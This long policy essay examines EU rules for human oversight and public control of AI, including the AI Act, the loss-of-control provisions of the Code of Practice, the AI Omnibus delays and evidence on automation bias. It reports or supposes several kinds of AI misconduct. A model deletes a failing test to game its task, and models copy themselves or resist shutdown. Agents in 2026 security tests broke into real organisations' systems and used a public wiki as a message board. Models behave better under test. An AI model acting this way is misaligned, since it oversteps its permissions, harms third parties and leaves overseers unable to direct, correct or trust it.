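Members have always relied on assistants to write amendments, and in a long voting session most follow a list that their group has prepared. A member who votes 200 times in an hour has 18 seconds for each vote, too little time to think each one through. Relying on AI differs in two ways. A member can ask an assistant why he chose a word, and he may lose his job if he misled her. Assistants in different groups also tend to make different mistakes, whereas if half the Parliament used the same AI model, its tendencies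 could enter the amendments of groups that believed they were opposing one another. Both differences are reasons to disclose the use of AI in drafting, though not to keep it out.

### Approval without a decision

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for people is that the law can't easily make them think about each case. Suppose a delivery platform's software proposes 600 courier suspensions a day, and three employees must decide on them. In an eight-hour shift, each employee has 2.4 minutes per case. If they approve nearly everything, the couriers are no better off than if the software had decided, even though the platform can truthfully say that a person made each decision.

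The formality can even make things worse. The employee takes the blame for a wrong suspension that she had neither the time nor the information to prevent. The company that designed the process and chose the number of staff looks less responsible than if the software had acted alone.

Several of the rules above address the risk that people simply approve what the machine proposes. Under *SCHUFA*, the machine's actual influence on the decision is what counts, so an employee's signature alone doesn't protect a company. The Platform Work Directive requires reasons for decisions such as closing a courier's account, and writing them forces an employee to look at the case at least briefly, unless the software writes them too. The ban that the Parliament wanted for judges goes furthest, because it would leave them no machine proposal to approve.

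Under that last remedy, a judge who gets no proposal needs more time for each case, and the platform could not send 600 files a day to three people. This slowdown may be the purpose of the remedy, because a duty to decide limits how many decisions a company can make, provided that an authority checks how long each one takes. If each suspension takes 20 minutes of an employee's time, the platform's three employees can handle 72 a day, and it will have to hire more people or suspend fewer couriers.

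A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking, though. If the software proposes only clear cases of fraud, a careful employee would also approve nearly all of them. An authority could identify careful employees by checking whether they reject weak cases, and the forced errors in the Spanish guideline would be useful for this.

### What a ban gives up

Keeping decisions with people has a different drawback when the machine would decide better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used records of New York bail hearings to compare judges with an algorithm that predicted which defendants would fail to return to court. In the simulation, the algorithm could have cut such failures by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. A person who spends months in jail because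 a judge misjudged him is also harmed, and a rule based only on harm done by machines does not account for him.

Defenders of human decisions can answer that a defendant is entitled to more than an accurate prediction. He can tell a judge that he missed his last hearing because his daughter was in hospital, and the judge can believe him or explain why she doesn't. An algorithm that treats him like others with a similar record may be right on average without addressing his explanation.

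This reply is good for decisions that pass judgement on someone, such as criminal sentences, but weaker where people mainly want the right result, as when checking a scan for a tumour.

The EU's bans also allow many of the most valuable uses. The police may use live face recognition to search for a missing child or a kidnapping victim, or to prevent an imminent threat to life, normally after a judge or an independent authority approves it. Article 5 bans software that infers emotions at work, but the Act doesn't treat tiredness as an emotion, so a system can still warn a lorry driver who is about to fall asleep. The 2018 weapons resolution exempted missile defence for a similar reason. Exceptions like these preserve benefits that a full ban would remove, but each one also gives the police or an army a reason to install equipment that is then available for other purposes.

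Lawmakers can lift a ban if the evidence changes, and the AI Act as adopted requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices in Article 5 every year. But a ban makes some of that evidence harder to collect. The Act exempts scientific research, so researchers could still test an algorithm on old court files, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, but those files can't show how judges would behave if they saw the algorithm's recommendation.

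## The position that the most capable models need public control

A stop function works only if someone in charge of a particular use can operate it, but a general-purpose AI model is used in many places. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a language model that occasionally deletes files its users told it to keep. An accountant who notices can stop the assistant on her own computer, but she can't stop the same model in thousands of other products, perhaps including a hospital's scheduling tool. Only the developer can replace the faulty version everywhere, and only if the model runs on servers the developer controls.

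Like the hotel recruiter, the accountant may see too few cases to notice the fault. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a developer whose model handles 100 million tasks a day has 10,000 cases a day to learn from. Before release, the model has no customers, so only the developer's staff can stop it.

Supporters of public control argue that public authorities, as well as developers, should have powers over the most capable models, because a developer that withdraws its best model loses customers to rivals and may prefer to wait for more evidence. Many EU politicians therefore want officials to be able to see a developer's safety tests, run their own and, if necessary, take the model off the market.

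### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models are among the most capable, and their harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread through the many products that use them.

As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, but 10,000 such chips would need 29 days. The measure is convenient because a developer knows how much computation it is using before anyone knows what the model can do. It is also crude, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less computation, so the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the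 Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

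- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from developing the model;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

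Article 55 doesn't mention a stop function. To reduce the risks, a developer may need a way to shut the model down everywhere, but the article lets the developer choose the method.

Recital 110's examples of systemic risk include major accidents, help with making weapons, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A model is aligned in this sense if it does what people actually want from it. Suppose a programmer tells a model to make sure her software passes all its tests, and the model deletes the one test that fails. This satisfies the literal instruction but defeats its purpose. She can easily restore the test, but a more capable model with access to a company's bank account or a power grid could do irreversible damage.

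The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. If a model copied itself to a server that the developer didn't know about, even the developer couldn't switch off that copy. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches" and does not claim that any model has behaved this way.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Two developers could claim to comply with Article 55 while doing very different things. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific than the article. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must convince the AI Office another way.

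The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine in models with systemic risk. Three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The fourth is loss of control, which the Code defines as the risk that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

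The word "reliably" matters when many copies of a model are running. If a model ignored one shutdown command in a thousand, almost every user would see it shut down whenever told to, but a developer that tried to halt 200,000 copies would leave about 200 running.

Under the Code, a developer first writes a framework that describes levels of risk and states which ones the developer will accept. For loss of control, one level might be that the model can switch off the monitoring on a test server. The developer then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators, allows a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the developer must reduce the risk before going further, which can mean postponing a release or withdrawing a model already on sale. It must also explain its reasoning in a report to the AI Office.

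The security measures treat the model itself as a possible insider threat because it might secretly copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage the developer's work. If a model did copy itself out, the developer would have five days to send a first report to the AI Office.

The Code's main weakness, which the Act's tests of human oversight share, is that developers choose the levels themselves and could describe them so that the next model just passes. The AI Office sees the framework and can object, but its officials have to find any flaw while knowing the model far less well than the developers who wrote the framework. A model may also behave better in a test than in real use if it can tell the difference.

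### The power to withdraw or recall a model

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists four articles that allow it to do so.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have experts do so, and demand access to it |
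| 93 | Have the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" these measures, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. Before a request is made, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the developer may offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. For example, the developer of the file-deleting model might promise to restore the previous version within a week, and the Commission could make that promise binding.

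A recall can do little once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and others have downloaded them. Article 93 concerns the European market, so a recall also would not stop a company from running the same model in California.

Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines, which began on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

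On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, by Cornelißen's count. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU and had found the supervision very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

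A day later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "in extreme cases" the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The publicly known steps are requests for information. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office was still preparing its first formal cases. The cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, could open in December or January.

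### Models that left their tests

Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that a model had entered the systems of real organisations during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google's model found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the test.

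These incidents support the case for control over developers, because no customer was using the models, so none could have stopped them. The organisations that the models entered had no say in the tests either. But the incidents are weaker evidence for the fear that a model will resist its developers. According to Google, its model misjudged where the test ended, which is different from ignoring a command to shut down. In the Code's terms, people failed to "reliably direct" the model.

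Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and recital 97 says that a developer's duties begin at that point. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from development, and the Code covers a model's whole life. If the Act applies only once a model is on the market, the AI Office would have no authority over it until then, by which time the most dangerous tests may be over. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers were thinking of planned trials, so a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the outside world may not count.

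Despite these doubts, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

Another case shows how much officials depend on what developers tell them. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report from the company, but Regnier would not say when. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the matter for weeks.

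### "Pace the frontier"

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address, a yearly speech to the European Parliament. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she mentioned agents that had escaped their test environments and warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She said the heads of the leading companies wanted to slow down work on "self-recursive models", which help to build their own successors. She agreed with them: "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

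Von der Leyen promised to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could support efforts to "pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The phrase comes from an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published four days earlier. He urged rival laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work on their premises and seek an exemption from US competition law.

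The reason for slowing down is that safety work takes time. If evaluators need six months to examine a model and a laboratory releases a new one every three months, the evaluators will finish examining only two of the four models released in a year. Slower releases would let them catch up, as would more evaluators, up to a point.

Amodei's request for an exemption suggests that public authorities could help laboratories coordinate a slowdown legally. EU competition law, like its US counterpart, restricts agreements between competitors and expressly mentions those that limit technical development, so laboratories that agreed among themselves to slow down might break the law. The Commission enforces EU competition law and could tell them what kind of cooperation it would accept.

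Some critics thought von der Leyen had borrowed too much from the companies. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that she had copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found her unusually direct but said she had offered no "clear red lines" and no plan for systems that nobody can show to be under meaningful human control.

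Other politicians thought the EU already had the law it needed. Shortly before the speech, Michael McNamara, an Irish Renew member, said that the EU had "already legislated for exactly this scenario". Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, called for full enforcement of its rules on systemic risk, according to LaCasse in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. They are right that the Act covers dangerous models, but it does not let the Commission set the pace of the whole industry, because Article 93 deals with individual models. If every new model passed its own assessment, the Commission could not order a pause just because new models were arriving too quickly.

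Five days after the speech, von der Leyen joined national leaders in signing the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories call for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want governments to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Germany and Spain signed, but the United States and China did not.

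### A treaty or an inspectorate

When the Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October, several members compared AI to nuclear weapons. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky calling for "a strategic AI restraint treaty, like we used to create for arms control". The treaty would have binding rules, include the United States and China, and build on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments that the G7 countries launched in 2023. Axel Voss, a German EPP member, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also wanted mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market and a duty to report incidents.

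Each proposal would depend on the other. A restraint treaty might forbid laboratories to let AI systems design their successors without human approval, but without inspections no country would know whether the others were complying. Inspectors could report a laboratory that did this, but there would be no agreed rule against it unless countries had signed a treaty. The Parliament's November resolution, which was modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, allowed for both.

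AI would be harder to inspect than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, while someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives. Training is easier to detect, since the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need a large building and more than ten megawatts of electricity. Inspectors who found the building would still have to establish what the chips were computing, so Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, asks governments to invest in technology that can verify this in the hardware.

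Members disagreed more about rules within the EU. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay, and the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba rejected self-regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" because they demanded more rules while European developers were falling behind. Lagodinsky replied that agents escaping from their test environments were a reason to strengthen safeguards. Voss, who is also an EPP member, supports strict control of the most capable models, so that position is not confined to the left.

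### Laboratories outside the EU

After von der Leyen's speech, sceptics in the Parliament pointed out that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). The EU has no police powers over a laboratory in San Francisco, and the US government has shown little interest in helping. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

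The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The campaign group PauseAI compares this with the GDPR, which changed how companies handle data worldwide without American participation. According to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, made this argument to members in Brussels that February. Fournes also pointed out that the chips used to train advanced models depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, with optics from the German company Zeiss.

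The EU's market gives it influence over models that companies want to sell there, but less over models they haven't released. A developer can avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model in-house, and the model may still do harm in Europe, as the wiki in Graz illustrates. The chip machines could in principle give the EU influence over unreleased models too, but the Dutch government decides on their export licences, and chips already in data centres would keep working. Refusing a licence would also hurt companies that make chips for cars and phones, so the EU could hardly carry out this threat often.

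### Pledges without enforcement

If a slowdown is voluntary and four laboratories wait for safety research while a fifth does not, the fifth wins customers and the other four come under pressure to resume. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had already rejected Amodei's proposal the day before von der Leyen spoke, arguing that competition gives laboratories an incentive to build safely.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has the same weakness. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it alongside six countries and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it toothless. The signatories did commit to strict compliance with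 safety standards under the oversight of national authorities (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), but a company that breaks this promise faces no penalty under the declaration.

Supporters of voluntary steps can reply that a treaty may take a decade, while laboratories can act next week. They can also point out that Article 93 lets the Commission make a developer's own commitments binding, so a promise to install a shutdown mechanism could become a legal duty for a model on the EU market. The second argument is strongest if the Commission uses this power. Otherwise, companies that keep their promises bear costs that the others avoid.

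### Losing access to the best models

Strict rules could also lead developers to withhold their best models from Europe, or the Commission could order a model off the market. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises companies to plan for one, because software built around a single model may stop working without it. Losing a model that a hospital uses to plan operations would also harm patients.

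The concern is especially awkward for von der Leyen, who said in the same speech that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to draw "the greatest value from it". That strategy depends on foreign companies continuing to sell their models to Europeans. Kokalari answers that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the global rules.

One reply is that lenient rules would not guarantee access either. US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a decision made elsewhere can quickly cut users off. A hospital therefore needs a second supplier or a model it can run itself, whatever the Commission does. The EU is also a large market, and a developer that left it would lose revenue to any rival willing to comply.

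The Commission can also limit the disruption its decisions cause. If it restricted only one dangerous function, such as a model's ability to act on other computers without approval, the hospital's planning tool would keep working. A full recall makes sense only if the model as a whole is dangerous, and in that case continued access is part of the problem.

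## The position that control rules must be workable for industry

The European People's Party, the ECR, many national governments and much of industry accept that people must control AI, but they want rules that companies can follow while still building AI in Europe. Arba Kokalari said in the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026) that rules that are too strict or unclear may discourage companies "from adding useful AI features, even when they are safe". Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, wanted to "remove obligations that cannot be implemented in practice", according to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. Supporters of this position got part of what they wanted in 2026, when the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

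### Duties without standards

Article 14 leaves the details of oversight to harmonised (EU-endorsed) standards. Without such a standard, a provider of hiring software has to guess what oversight is required. It might spend six months building a screen that lets recruiters override a ranking, then learn that the standard also calls for an alert when selection rates for men and women diverge. If it guesses wrong, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

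The lack of a standard can prevent some companies from selling their products, as well as leaving them uncertain. If no standard exists, the provider of face-recognition software needs an assessment by an independent body. Countries were slow to set up the system that authorises these bodies, and without an assessment the provider can't legally sell its software, however good its oversight is. The argument is weaker for hiring software, because its provider assesses itself and may comply without a standard.

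The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Drafting the standards has been slow partly because the Commission requested them more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, so the drafters began with requirements that lawmakers were still changing. The procedure also takes time, since committees work by consensus and national members then comment and vote. The drafters could not simply copy international AI standards, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to the people affected. The draft standard on human oversight still needs revision and approval.

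### Two laws for one product

A company that makes an AI-controlled ventilator must show under medical device law that doctors can use it safely, and under the AI Act that people can oversee it. Axel Voss described the EPP's goal as "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies".

The Omnibus itself casts some doubt on this complaint. Recital 37 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and that companies could already combine their risk assessments and quality systems. But the ventilator company still has to work out which test satisfies which law, and the Commission's guidelines on this aren't due until August 2027.

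### Influence without developers

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the economic case for workable rules in his 2024 report for the Commission on European competitiveness. He attributed much of the EU's productivity gap with the United States to technology. He noted that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, while the EU had about 100 laws on technology. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the AI Act.

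Kokalari's view that Europe can't shape global rules without its own AI developers is plausible, because companies that build AI systems learn which safeguards work and supply many of the engineers who write standards. If those companies were all based in California or Shenzhen, EU officials would depend on foreign companies to tell them whether a stop function was feasible.

Still, the Omnibus is an indirect way to foster European AI developers. It postponed duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not those for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. American providers of hiring software benefit from the delay as much as European ones. The delay might help a European start-up survive, but the company would still be far from rivaling OpenAI.

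### Estimates of the cost

In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance. Together that is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a higher range to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems.

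In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, put the cost far higher, at €31 billion over five years for the European economy and up to €400,000 for a small company that deploys a high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that much of the €400,000 figure was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have.

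All of these figures are forecasts, since the high-risk duties have never applied. They suggest that the burden would be heaviest for companies with few customers. A cost of €40,400 comes to €202 each when spread over 200 customers, but a start-up with one customer has to recover it all from that customer. This difference is a better argument for the simpler paperwork that the Omnibus gives smaller companies than for a delay for everyone.

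The Commission also estimated in 2021 that human oversight would cost each user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If an employee costs €40 an hour, that pays for 125 to 200 hours. A hotel chain that receives 400 job applications a month could then spend about one and a half to two and a half minutes on each, so the estimated cost is low partly because it covers so little oversight.

### The AI Omnibus step by step

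Under the Omnibus proposed on 19 November 2025, the high-risk duties would begin some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. In March 2026 the Parliament chose fixed dates instead, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. With fixed dates, companies know when their staff and software must be ready, but they lose the protection that a flexible date would have given them against further delays to the standards.

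Talks between the Parliament and the Council failed in April. In *EPP stalls AI omnibus negotiations with far right*, Greens/EFA accused the EPP and part of Renew of caring more about exempting industry than about banning nudification apps. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), Kokalari said the deal made the rules "more workable in practice". The Council presidency welcomed lower administrative costs and more legal certainty.

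The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original start of duties | New start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

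The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force, which required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Companies now only have to support their staff's learning, and the law expressly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, but only from the new dates. Until then, a hotel recruiter may oversee software with very little training in it.

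### Article 14 after the Omnibus

Although the Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone, it may reduce the number of products that the article covers.

Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit the human oversight duty and other duties for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones, and the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. For a ventilator that uses AI, the Commission might decide that medical device law already ensures that a doctor can take over. Whether this weakens human control depends on how closely the Commission compares the two laws, because a rule requiring an off switch, for instance, does not ensure that the doctor can tell when to use it.

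The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger counts as a safety component, but software that sends lifts to different floors to shorten waiting times doesn't, unless its failure would endanger someone.

### Stopping a machine

Machinery got a broader exemption. Article 14 will no longer apply directly to AI in products such as factory robots and driverless forklifts. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

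The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023. It applies from January 2027 and already sets strict rules for stopping machines. Most machines must have an emergency stop that works at all times and halts the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. After someone presses it, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

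If a machine's behaviour evolves as it learns, people must be able to correct it "at all times". The Parliament used the same phrase for all AI in January 2021. A supervisor must, where relevant, be able to stop a driverless forklift remotely or move it to a safe position, and the forklift must not run while this function is inactive. Manufacturers must also avoid designs that require people to concentrate on monitoring for long periods. Article 14 contains no such rule, though one could help a recruiter who checks rankings all day.

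The move may therefore only slightly reduce people's control over physical danger. The Machinery Regulation has less developed rules on helping operators understand the system. It requires manufacturers to make self-evolving machines explain their planned actions to operators, but it doesn't mention automation bias or list the ability to disregard a particular output. If an AI system tells a technician that a worn brake is safe and she believes it, an emergency stop is of little help.

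The new requirements are supposed to fill this gap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, although its existing safety requirements still apply. The EPP's wish for less duplication could also hinder the new requirements. After the May deal, Voss called for "generally avoiding any additional requirements for AI in sector-specific legislation". But the EU has taken machinery out of most of the AI Act, so the oversight duty will be lost for machinery unless the EU puts it elsewhere.

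### Who pays for the delay

Critics reply that the people harmed by faulty AI bear the consequences of a delay. If the hotel chain's faulty update kept 36 women a month off the shortlist and nobody noticed, 576 women would be left off during the 16 months between the old date and the new one. Equality law and the GDPR already give these women some protection, but the AI Act's oversight duties are meant to let the company find the problem before anyone complains.

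Some effects of the delay will outlast it, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The original Act had this exemption too, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date along with the duties. If a provider sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

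The delay also rewards companies that did not prepare. Suppose one provider hired two engineers in 2025 to build oversight tools while its rival waited. The first provider has paid their salaries for more than a year and gained no legal advantage, so it may wait before the next deadline too. Supporters of the delay can answer that the first provider's customers get a better product, and that the standards bodies, not the companies, missed their deadlines. These points help defend the companies that waited against the charge of laziness, but they do less to address the concern that delays discourage early preparation.

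Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and The Left believed the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right about the demands, they will be just as excessive after the delay to December 2027. The delay helps most if the main problem is the missing standards, and only if those standards are ready well before the duties apply.

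### The AI Liability Directive

A company could instead design its own controls and pay for the harm when they fail. This would suit advocates of lighter rules in some ways, since a company that harms nobody would have little to pay. In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to claim compensation under national law.

Suppose exam software wrongly reports a student for cheating, and she loses her university place. To win damages from the software's provider, she would normally have to prove that the provider was at fault and that its fault caused the false report. The evidence is in the provider's files, and even with them she might not be able to explain why the software flagged her.

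Under the directive, if her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the provider to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and a provider that refused would have been presumed at fault. If she could then show a relevant breach of the AI Act, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the false report, unless the provider proved otherwise. Relevant breaches included a provider designing a system that people could not effectively oversee and a deployer failing to suspend a system when it should have. Inspectors would have checked for poor human oversight, and victims could also have relied on it in court.

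In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it foresaw no agreement. Governments had made little progress on it in the Council. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Voss, the Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, criticised the decision, so not everyone who supported simpler rules wanted to drop the directive.

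A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, fills part of the gap. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault and lets courts order disclosure. It covers only injury, property damage and loss of data, so it would help a patient whose insulin pump gave the wrong dose but not the student.

In the October 2026 debate, Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. This would matter if a model broke into another organisation's systems before the model went on sale, a case the AI Act may not cover. Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. However, the Act's rules on exam software do not apply until December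 2027, and they do not provide compensation for students harmed by it.

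## Whether a person can notice a failure and stop the system in time

The EU's rules on human oversight rely on an overseer to notice that a system has failed, judge the failure correctly, act in time, and then bring the system to a safe state. Each step lowers the chance of success. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the steps fail independently, all four succeed about 66% of the time. At 80% per step, all four succeed about 41% of the time.

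Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that make people responsible for overseeing government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, but most of the evidence suggests they do it badly. He also thinks such policies can shield an agency from blame for buying faulty software.

### Noticing the failure

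Most systems work most of the time, so an overseer spends long periods watching nothing go wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the machine. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her conclusion that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". It also describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose only job was to watch the road and the car, was watching a television show on her phone.

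Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice. Researchers can measure errors of commission fairly easily by planting wrong advice and counting how often people accept it.

People catch some kinds of planted errors much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system but in fact prepared by the researchers. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

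If this pattern holds elsewhere, overseers are best at catching errors that a simple program could also catch. A recruiter would notice that the software had given an applicant the wrong date of birth, but would probably miss that it undervalued part-time work.

The participants also rejected correct figures. One table reported emissions from electricity in two legitimate ways, and 79% of participants corrected a figure that was already right.

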